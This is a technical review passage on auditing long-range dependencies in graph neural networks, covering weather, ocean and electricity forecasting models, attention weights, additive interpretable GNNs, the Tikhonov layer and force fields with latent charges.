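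These two amino acids are 35 positions apart on the chain, but folding brings them close together. The GNN links beads that are near each other in space, so information probably crosses only one or two links to get from one to the other. A biologist might call this interaction long-range even though it is local when measured in hops. An auditor should therefore ask which kind of distance the user means before deciding that a force field lacks long-range dependencies.

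The scores also distinguished two ways NTL9 folds. The contacts between the first and second strands stabilise last on one route and form first on the other. Earlier simulations had found the same two routes, so this result illustrates that the model learned known behaviour. A claim about the effect of a particular pair of amino acids, such as valine 3 and glutamate 38, is more specific, and chemists could test it by replacing one of the two.

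### Tracing a weather forecast back to observations

Weather services already had tools for finding which observations a forecast depends on. They developed these tools for data assimilation, which combines new observations with an earlier forecast to estimate the current state of the atmosphere. With a physical model, the tools require a companion program to calculate derivatives, but neural-network software calculates derivatives automatically.

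In *Using Data Assimilation Tools to Dissect GraphDOP*, Laloyaux, Alexe and colleagues (2025) applied these tools to a model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). GraphDOP makes forecasts directly from satellite and ground measurements. It uses graph attention to gather these measurements onto 40,320 points around the globe, roughly 110 km apart. The points then exchange information through attention within a limited window. Laloyaux and colleagues trained a version on data from a selection of instruments so they could analyse it on a single processor.

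They first calculated sensitivities, which are influences with the sign kept. One example was a 12-hour temperature forecast for Kerguelen, a remote island in the southern Indian Ocean. By the end of training, the forecast responded most to satellite measurements west of the island, which fits the strong westerly winds there. After 1,500 training steps, only measurements between 32 and 74 degrees south had any effect. After 50,000 steps, the band extended from 18 degrees south to the pole. The architecture had not changed, so an auditor relying on the early map would have underestimated its reach.

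A second example was a storm that struck Ireland in November 2022. Laloyaux and colleagues traced forecasts of surface pressure there to satellite measurements of water vapour. For the one-day forecast, the most influential measurements lay slightly west of Ireland, where the storm was at the time. For the two- and three-day forecasts, they lay farther west, around the low-pressure systems over the Atlantic.

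The maps make it plausible that GraphDOP follows moving weather systems. But Laloyaux and colleagues judged the match by eye, and they describe part of their interpretation as speculation. Two cases are also too few to show how often the model relies on the wrong region. A stricter check would compare GraphDOP's sensitivities with those of a physical model for the same storms. A simpler one would use the weather system's speed. A system moving at 15 metres per second covers about 1,300 km a day, so the most influential region should move upwind by about that distance for each extra day of the forecast.

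Sensitivity does not show whether an observation made the forecast better or worse. For that, Laloyaux and colleagues used a measure called forecast sensitivity-based observation impact. Let $x_a$ be the actual observations, $x_b$ the values that GraphDOP had predicted for them 12 hours earlier, and $e$ the squared error of the new forecast. The impact of observation $i$ can be written as

$$I_i = \big(x_{a,i} - x_{b,i}\big)\cdot \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\partial e}{\partial x_i}\Big|_{x_b} + \frac{\partial e}{\partial x_i}\Big|_{x_a}\right)$$

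Suppose a ship reports a pressure 2 units below the predicted value, and the derivative of the forecast error is 0.3 at the predicted value and 0.1 at the observed one. The impact is the difference in pressure times the average derivative, −2 × 0.2 = −0.4, so the report reduced the error. This calculation is integrated gradients applied to the forecast error, with the earlier prediction as the baseline and the average derivative estimated from only the predicted and observed values. The earlier prediction is a natural baseline because it is the model's estimate before the observation arrived.

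Over two months, most types of observation reduced the error of 12-hour forecasts on average, but two channels of a microwave satellite instrument increased it. Both channels respond to a mixture of the Earth's surface and the atmosphere, which may make them hard for the model to use. This finding is useful because these inputs may be harming the model, but Laloyaux and colleagues have not yet tested whether removing them improves the forecasts. They also found that surface-pressure readings from remote places, such as the oceans, had more impact than readings from Europe and the United States. The same is true in physical forecasting systems, so this result mainly confirms that the measure works.

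The most useful result for long-range dependence comes from temperature forecasts at a few weather balloon stations around the Antarctic coast. For one-day forecasts, the balloons' temperature readings accounted for 3% of the change in error and an infrared satellite channel for 2%. The channel's impact came almost entirely from measurements very close to the coast. For four-day forecasts, the balloons' share fell to 0.5% and the satellite channel's rose to 3%. The inputs that matter therefore depend on how far ahead the model predicts, so an audit of one-day forecasts is not enough to approve a model for longer ones.

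### Faults in an ocean graph and a missed rainfall forecast

An auditor can find some missing dependencies before training. *GNN-VIEW* (Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues, 2026) introduces a browser tool that displays the graphs of weather and ocean models and highlights unusual nodes and links. These models usually copy measurements from a fine grid onto a coarser mesh, pass messages across the mesh, and copy the results back to the grid.

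They examined the graph of an ocean model called Njord and found several faults:

- Some grid points in the Kara Sea, north of Russia, had no link to the mesh, so the model never received their data.
- A link crossed Wales and joined bodies of water that land separates.
- Isolated mesh nodes on Denmark's west coast left the Baltic Sea cut off from the rest of the ocean.

These faults affect where information can travel in the graph. Training can't move information out of an isolated sea, and attributions for a trained model would show only that the distant inputs had no effect. Fixing the faults takes some judgement. Highlighting links longer than 250 km singled out the one across Wales, but a threshold of 200 km also highlighted legitimate links. Njord's developers have a repair step for isolated parts, and Lucatelli and colleagues present the tool as a way to decide when to use that step.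 They don't measure how much the faults affect the forecasts.

The tool can also calculate Input×Gradient and integrated gradients for a trained model. Lucatelli and colleagues used it on a GNN similar to GraphCast to study Hurricane Laura, which struck the United States in August 2020. At the point on land they chose, the model predicted the temperature near the ground accurately but the rainfall poorly. The temperature forecast relied mainly on the temperature around that point six hours earlier. The rainfall forecast relied on many inputs, most heavily on pressure-related and temperature fields at higher altitudes and only a little on moisture and wind.

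Lucatelli and colleagues hypothesize that the model, which has a coarse grid, may have inferred rain from large-scale weather patterns instead of from the processes that cause it. Temperature usually changes less than rainfall in six hours, so the two forecasts might rely on different inputs even when both are accurate. Comparing this case with rainfall forecasts that the model got right would show whether the pattern is related to the error. The ranking also adds up each field's attributions over the whole globe, so a high-altitude field could rank first because of the air directly above the point. Swapping in distant weather from other days, as in the test for GraphCast's cyclone feature, would show whether remote air affects the forecast.

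The attributions passed two checks. When Lucatelli and colleagues replaced the model's weights with random ones, the attributions changed substantially, so they depended on what the model had learned. Removing the inputs with the highest attributions changed the predictions more than removing inputs at random. These checks support the claim that the highlighted inputs affected the forecast, but they cannot establish that the model was right to use them.

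### What links add to electricity forecasts

An electricity company can link regions or local cables in a graph and use a GNN to forecast demand. The GNN can beat a separate model for each place even if no messages pass between places, because it uses the same weights everywhere and every place benefits from the data of all the others. Better forecasts than those of separate models are therefore not enough to show that the links help.

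Campagne, Amara-Ouali and colleagues (2026), in *A Diagnostic Protocol for GNNs in Electricity Load Forecasting*, separate these two effects. They compare the GNN with a separate network for each node, a single network that all nodes share, and a copy of the GNN trained without links. They tested the models on 500 British feeders (cables that each supply a group of customers) and 319 individual electricity customers, using deliberately short histories. The table gives the average error per node, relative to how much that node's demand normally varies:

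| Model | Feeders, 30 hours | Feeders, 10 days | Customers, 11 days | Customers, 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate network per node | 1.0509 | 0.8956 | 0.3030 | 0.2776 |
| One shared network | 0.9074 | 0.8013 | 0.2804 | 0.2770 |
| GNN without links | 0.8894 | 0.7941 | 0.2827 | 0.2797 |
| GNN with links | 0.8808 | 0.7745 | 0.2775 | 0.2752 |

On the feeders, with 30 hours of data, sharing weights accounts for 84% of the GNN's advantage over separate networks and the links account for 5%. With ten days of data, the figures are 78% and 16%. Separate networks are a weak baseline here because they overfit such short records, but sharing still accounts for about two thirds of the advantage over a stronger separate model for each feeder. For the customers, the benefit of the links is too small to distinguish reliably from zero.

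Campagne and colleagues also rewired the feeders' graph so that each node kept its number of links but had arbitrary neighbours. In their main comparison, this removed 52% of the links' benefit with 30 hours of data and 93% with ten days. Some of the benefit in these datasets therefore depends on having the right neighbours, which the forecast errors alone would not have shown.

Campagne and colleagues also created artificial data in which each node had a noisy temperature reading and its neighbours had similar true temperatures. The links helped because the GNN could average out the noise, and they gave no advantage when the noise was removed. This illustrates one way neighbours can help, but Campagne and colleagues designed the data to produce this effect and don't claim that it explains the results on real feeders.

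The protocol measures whether links are useful, which is different from whether a trained model relies on them. The GNN without links is trained separately, so it can learn to make up for the missing neighbours. Suppose two feeders always have the same demand. A GNN could base half of its forecast for one feeder on data from the other and still be no more accurate than a model without links. An operator would then be right to drop the graph. But a customer worried about privacy would still want to know that their consumption affects a neighbour's forecast. To test this, the auditor would have to change the customer's inputs in the trained model and check whether the neighbour's forecast changes.

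Link explanations are also limited because an explainer can score only the links that the graph contains. Campagne and colleagues built the feeders' graph starting from each node's five strongest neighbours. If a feeder's demand follows the demand of a factory on an unlinked feeder, no explanation of the GNN will highlight that connection. Information about the factory may still arrive through intermediate nodes, but the model cannot use it if the factory's feeder is out of reach. For the same reason, Campagne and colleagues limit their negative results to the graphs and models that they tried. Finding a missing relation requires training with a different graph or analysing the demand data directly.

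It also helps to check whether a graph model uses its graph. In a separate benchmark on the feeders, tuning selected a setting for one GNN, ChebConv, with which it passes no messages between nodes. Its error was 167.3 kWh, slightly below the 170.2 kWh of Chronos-2, a general forecasting model that has no graph. ChebConv's settings are enough to show that its accuracy did not come from communication between feeders.

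### Attention and the effect of neighbours

In *GraphToolbox*, the same research group (Campagne, Amara-Ouali and colleagues, 2026) examined forecasts for France's 12 administrative regions. They trained ten GNN designs with and without links between regions and kept everything else fixed. The links reduced the average error of the national forecast from 984 to 951 megawatts, although two designs did better without them. The error of the best design in the wider benchmark varied by about 31 megawatts when they retrained it from different random starts, so a single comparison of one design with and without links would be unreliable.

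They also compared attention weights with occlusion, a direct test of influence that replaces one region's inputs with a baseline and measures how much another region's forecast changes. On one graph, the attention weights agreed only moderately with the occlusion results. On another, each sending region had effectively the same weight regardless of which region received its message.

The design of some attention models makes this second result easy to produce. In GAT, each weight starts from the sum of a number $s_u$ for the sender and a number $r_v$ for the receiver. If the function that GAT applies to this sum were linear, the receiver's number would cancel:

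$$w_{vu} = \frac{e^{s_u + r_v}}{\sum_{u'} e^{s_{u'} + r_v}} = \frac{e^{s_u}}{\sum_{u'} e^{s_{u'}}}$$

GAT's actual function has a bend at zero, so the cancellation is exact only when all the sums for a receiver are on the same side of zero. Even when they aren't, the senders rank in the same order for every receiver. If nearly all regions link to one another, a map of the weights may show Paris with the largest weight for every region. This pattern may only reflect how GAT calculates its weights, but a grid operator could easily read it as evidence that demand in Brittany and Provence depends on Paris.

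Occlusion is a more direct way to answer the operator's question. But like deletion, it can miss redundant information, such as the similar weather of neighbouring regions, so the operator should also replace the inputs of several regions at once.

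## Models built so that distant dependencies can be read directly

Occlusion, attribution and probing are ways to examine models that were not designed for inspection. Designers can instead restrict a model's structure so that people can read its terms directly.

*The Intelligible and Effective Graph Neural Additive Networks* (Bechler-Speicher, Globerson and Gilad-Bachrach, 2024) argues for this approach in criminal justice, healthcare and finance. It points out that explanations added after training often have no guarantee of correctness and can leave faults hidden. Self-explaining GNNs that select a subgraph still have this problem, because the selected nodes can simply encode the answer.

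### Graph neural additive networks

A graph neural additive network (GNAN) doesn't pass messages. For node $i$ and feature $k$, it computes

$$[h_i]_k = \sum_j \frac{1}{n_i(d_{ij})}\;\rho\!\left(\frac{1}{1+d_{ij}}\right) f_k(x_{jk})$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the hop distance between $i$ and $j$, and $n_i(d)$ is the number of nodes at distance $d$ from $i$. The functions $\rho$ and $f_k$ are small neural networks that each take a single number as input. The model adds up the results for all features to get the node's score. An auditor can plot every learned function, and together the plots describe the model completely.

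Suppose a lender's model uses only missed payments, with $f(0)=0$, $f(1)=-1$ and $f(2)=-3$. The distance function $\rho$ is 1 for the applicant, 0.4 at one hop and 0.2 at two hops. The applicant has missed no payments. One of their two contacts has missed one, and one of the four people two hops away has missed two. The contributions are:

- **The contact:** $\tfrac12 \times 0.4 \times (-1) = -0.20$
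- **The stranger:** $\tfrac14 \times 0.2 \times (-3) = -0.15$

The score is −0.35, and the stranger accounts for 43% of it. If the lender considers this unacceptable, it can set $\rho$ to 0 for distances of two or more hops and check how much accuracy the model loses.

Everyone two hops away shares the distance curve's weight of 0.2, so if there were 40 of them instead of four, the same stranger would contribute only −0.015. Only the relative heights of the curve matter, because doubling $\rho$ and halving every $f_k$ leaves the model unchanged.

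GNAN adds up the scores of all nodes to make a prediction for a whole graph. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues trained such a model to recognise molecules that cause mutations. One distance curve, 14 values for atom types and a constant describe it fully. The curve falls with distance, and the values for nitrogen and phosphorus slightly lower the score. A chemist might question the value for nitrogen, because nitro groups are a well-known cause of mutations. The model gives every nitrogen atom the same value and adjusts it only for the atom's position, so it can't account for whether the neighbouring atoms are oxygen.

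Readability also depends on the number of curves. For PubMed, a citation network with 500 word features and three classes, a full description takes 1,500 feature curves and three distance curves.

### What additive models cannot express

GNAN cannot combine the features of a single node. In the Marked PathCopy task, it would score the mark and the label separately, so a distractor's label would count as much as the source's label at the same distance.

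In *Ex-GraphRAG*, Kor Sade, Arun and colleagues (2026) remove this limit with M-GNAN, a multivariate version that replaces the separate $f_k$ with one network that takes a whole group of features. This network could give a label weight only on the node marked as the source. They designed it for text embeddings, long vectors whose individual entries have no meaning alone. An auditor can still read each node's exact contribution and the distance curve, but not why a node received its score, because nobody can plot a function of 768 inputs.

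Neither version can model interactions between features of different nodes. Suppose a grid operator wants a warning when exactly one of two distant switches is open. An additive score has the form $g(x) + h(y)$, where $x$ and $y$ are 1 for an open switch and 0 for a closed one. The scores for the two cases that need a warning add up to $g(0)+g(1)+h(0)+h(1)$, and so do the scores for the two cases that don't. The warning cases therefore can't both score above a threshold while the other two score below it.

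In whole-graph tasks, each node's weight depends on the shape of the graph but not on other nodes' features, so no two nodes' features interact in the score. The measure of Bamberger and colleagues, which uses interactions between pairs of nodes, therefore gives a range of 0 whatever the distance curve looks like.

### Accuracy of the additive models

The loss of accuracy varies widely between tasks. *Evaluating Graph Neural Additive Networks for Multi-Label Node Classification* (Vlas, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, tested GNAN on two datasets. DBLP links co-authors, who usually work in the same areas, while PCG links interacting proteins, which rarely share labels.

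| Study | Task | Additive model | Best ordinary GNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bechler-Speicher and colleagues | Paper topics (ogbn-arxiv), accuracy | 74.1% | 74.0% |
| Bechler-Speicher and colleagues | Mutagenicity, accuracy | 72.2% | 73.1% |
| Bechler-Speicher and colleagues | Tumour suppression (NCI1), accuracy | 76.9% | 80.5% |
| Kor Sade and colleagues | Biomedical questions, one-hop retrieval, top answer correct | 28.5% | 29.7% |
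| Kor Sade and colleagues | Biomedical questions, three-hop retrieval, top answer correct | 29.3% | 34.1% |
| Vlas | Research areas (DBLP), average precision | 0.850 | 0.893 |
| Vlas | Protein labels (PCG), average precision | 0.160 | 0.210 |

GNAN was best or second best on nine of the 13 tasks that Bechler-Speicher and colleagues tested. These include three molecular properties from QM9 that they describe as long-range. GNAN had the lowest error on all three, but its lead was smaller than the variation between runs, and QM9 molecules are small, so this is weak evidence that GNAN captures long-range dependencies better than ordinary models.

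The distance curves in the Delft thesis show how an auditor could misread an exact explanation. On DBLP, three training runs gave nearly the same curve, with 78% of the weight within two hops. On PCG, only 35% was within two hops, and the three runs gave different curves. The PCG model had learned very little, since its average precision was close to the value of about 0.13 expected from ranking the proteins at random. Its flat curve is therefore weak evidence of a long-range dependency. Before interpreting a curve, an auditor should check the model's accuracy and whether retraining produces a similar curve.

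Vlas suggests that PCG requires combinations of features that GNAN can't represent. That is plausible, but the two datasets differ in many other ways, and the thesis leaves tests on controlled synthetic graphs to future work. Training M-GNAN on PCG with all features in one group would test the explanation more directly.

### An exact score inside a larger system

Kor Sade and colleagues used M-GNAN in a system that answers biomedical questions. The system retrieves part of a knowledge graph, and the GNN turns it into a vector for a language model. The language model also receives the retrieved nodes as text.

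For one question examined in detail, which asked for tablets or capsules that act on the protein MAPK1, three of about 200 retrieved nodes supplied roughly 60% of the encoder's total importance. But keeping only each question's 25 highest-scoring nodes in the text lowered the share of correct top answers from 28.5% to 25.7% with one-hop retrieval and from 29.3% to 21.2% with three-hop retrieval.

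Kor Sade and colleagues attribute the drop to the loss of "bridge nodes", which have low scores but connect important nodes to each other. Removing most of the text may also have removed correct answers. For example, the question about MAPK1 asks for medicines, but its three highest-scoring nodes are all genes or proteins. Removing only the bridge nodes would distinguish between these explanations.

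In either case, the scores are exact only for the encoder. Another neural network transforms the encoder's output, and the language model reads the text separately, so a node can matter to the answer despite a score near zero. Kor Sade and colleagues acknowledge that an additive encoder loses some accuracy, but consider the loss justified where users need faithful attributions. They used a single dataset and don't report the variation between training runs, so the small gap with one-hop retrieval may be noise.

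### The generalised Tikhonov layer

GNAN applies the same distance curve to every node. Tremblay, Ricaud and Bianchi (2026), in *A Generalized Tikhonov Layer for Interpretable-by-design Graph Neural Networks*, propose a layer in which the effect of distance can vary across the graph. For one input value $x_i$ per node, the output $z$ minimises

$$\sum_i q_i (x_i - z_i)^2 + z^\top p(L)\, z$$

A node with a large importance $q_i$ keeps its own input, while a node with a small one takes its value mostly from the rest of the graph. The matrix $L$ describes the links, and $p$ is a learned polynomial. If $p$ is increasing, the second term favours similar values at linked nodes, and if it is decreasing, it favours different values. The solution is $z = Rx$, with

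$$R = (p(L) + Q)^{-1} Q$$

where $Q$ is the diagonal matrix of the importances.

For example, suppose that on a path a–b–c, c has input 6, b has input 0, and the second term uses the squared differences between linked nodes. If $q_c = 1$ and the other two importances are almost 0, all three outputs are close to 6. If $q_b$ rises to 1, the outputs at a and b fall to about 2 and the output at c to about 4. The weight of c's input in a's output drops from 1 to 1/3 because b's output is now also kept close to b's own input.

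In the actual layer, $p$ is always positive, so signals also fade with distance. Tremblay and colleagues prove that

$$|R_{ij}| \le 2\sqrt{\frac{q_j}{q_i}}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{2\,d_{ij}}{K\sqrt{\kappa}}\right)$$

where $K$ is the degree of $p$ and $\kappa$ tends to grow as importances shrink. Small importances therefore allow long-range influence but don't guarantee it. A Tikhonov model failed to copy most labels over 20 hops in Bianchi's test, for instance. An auditor can avoid relying on the bound by computing $R_{ij}$ itself.

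Tremblay and colleagues report results on synthetic graphs. On one task, the model had to decide whether two tightly connected groups of nodes were at least four hops apart. It was right 99.9% of the time on average, compared with 97% for GIN in earlier work. On another, it predicted a graph's diameter with an average error of 1.20 hops, compared with about 1.6 for the best deep message-passing model and 1.05 for the best transformer.

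They also generated graphs in which they could vary how much information the features and the links carried. The median importance was high when the features carried most of the signal and low when the links did. This is good evidence that the importances can reveal which source a model uses.

A harder problem is that a separate GNN, the Q-network, computes the importances from the whole input, and it can be as deep and opaque as any other GNN. In the task with two groups, the path between them had low importances, and Tremblay and colleagues conclude that the layer used the path to measure the distance. But the Q-network had five layers that each reached three hops, so it could have measured a four-hop distance itself and encoded it in the importances.

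The designers reply to such concerns that their explanation is part of the calculation. They prove that if $p$ stays the same, changing any importance changes $R$, and that $R$ determines $p$ and $Q$ up to a common factor. They acknowledge that the Q-network may still learn shortcuts or encode the label. $R_{ij}$ also leaves out the influence of a node's features on other nodes' importances, and the proofs don't cover it. An auditor should therefore also measure influence through the Q-network.

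Different settings can also produce opposite explanations. On a task that required detecting a triangle, one version gave the triangle's nodes high importance and another gave them low importance. Both averaged 95% accuracy, and Tremblay and colleagues consider both explanations valid. On the diameter task, a version with a lower average error, 1.12 hops, had a polynomial that was harder to interpret. Tremblay and colleagues suggest adding a training objective that favours some explanations over others.

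### Latent charges in force fields

Force fields can use a readable term that chemists already know. Kim, King and colleagues (2024), in *Learning charges and long-range interactions from energies and forces*, extend a method called latent Ewald summation (LES). A local network predicts a charge $q_i$ for each atom from its surroundings, and the model adds their electrostatic energy to an ordinary short-range energy:

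$$E = E^{\text{short}} + \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{1}{4\pi\varepsilon_0}\sum_{i,j} \big[1-\varphi(r_{ij})\big]\frac{q_i q_j}{r_{ij}}$$

The function $\varphi$ falls quickly from 1 to 0 as the distance $r_{ij}$ grows, so beyond a few ångströms the second term is Coulomb's law. Opposite unit charges contribute about −33 kcal/mol at 10 Å and half that at 20 Å. This term multiplies the charges of distant atoms, so unlike GNAN, it can express an interaction between them.

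The charges are latent because the training data contain only energies and forces. Kim and colleagues first checked them in simulated systems with known charges. In a gas of 128 charged particles, the model recovered the charges almost exactly from ten training configurations. It also recovered the charges in a salt solution from a few hundred configurations. Flipping the sign of every charge leaves the energy unchanged, so the researchers have to choose the signs using chemical knowledge.

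The clearest gain in accuracy came from a pair of gold atoms on a magnesium oxide surface. Aluminium atoms more than 10 Å away determine whether the pair prefers to lie flat or stand upright. The table gives the energy of the flat position minus that of the upright one, in thousandths of an electronvolt:

| Surface | Quantum calculation | Short-range model | Model with latent charges |
|---|---|---|---|
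| With aluminium | −67 | 431 | −71 |
| Without aluminium | 935 | 431 | 931 |

The short-range model gives the same answer for both surfaces because the aluminium is outside its range. The readable term supplies this missing dependency, so it makes the model easier to inspect without making it less accurate. Kim and Cheng (2025) report in *Long-range electrostatics for machine learning interatomic potentials is easier than we thought* that adding LES also reduced the force errors of five architectures on liquid water.

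The latent charges need not match those from quantum calculations. In the gold system they were generally much smaller, although the changes caused by the aluminium followed a similar pattern. Kim and colleagues suggest interpreting them as "response charges", which capture the shifts in charge that matter for energies and forces.

Kim and Cheng reply that atoms have no unique correct charge, because chemists can divide a molecule's electron cloud among its atoms in several ways. They prefer to test the charges on measurable quantities. For small peptides, the latent charges predicted the dipole moment almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.993$), even though they differed considerably from the charges given by a standard method. This result supports using the latent charges to calculate forces between distant molecules, but it is weaker evidence about any single atom's charge, because many sets of charges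 produce the same dipole.

An auditor can calculate the long-range energy of two atoms from their charges, but can't tell why the network assigned those charges or how it calculated the short-range energy. The network's input is also limited to an atom's surroundings, so its predictions may not reflect a charge that moves because of a distant change. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the method has no theoretical guarantee in such cases.

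Coulomb's law may also be the wrong formula for the interaction between latent charges. Mobile charges in a material can screen the interaction between distant charges, making it fall faster than $1/r$. In *When do machine-learning potentials need a configuration-dependent kernel*, Chen and Rignanese (2026) simulated a system with adjustable screening. With strong screening, a model that used the Coulomb formula underestimated large-scale variations in charge by 43%, while a model that learned the interaction was within 3%.

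When the screening was uniform, a linear version of the model did as well as the nonlinear one. The linear version's interaction doesn't depend on how the atoms are arranged, so an auditor could plot it much like GNAN's distance function. When the screening varied from place to place, only the nonlinear version responded to changes in the material between distant charges, and its force errors were 27–41% lower than those of models with a fixed interaction. No single distance curve can describe the nonlinear version, because the effect of one charge on another depends on their surroundings.
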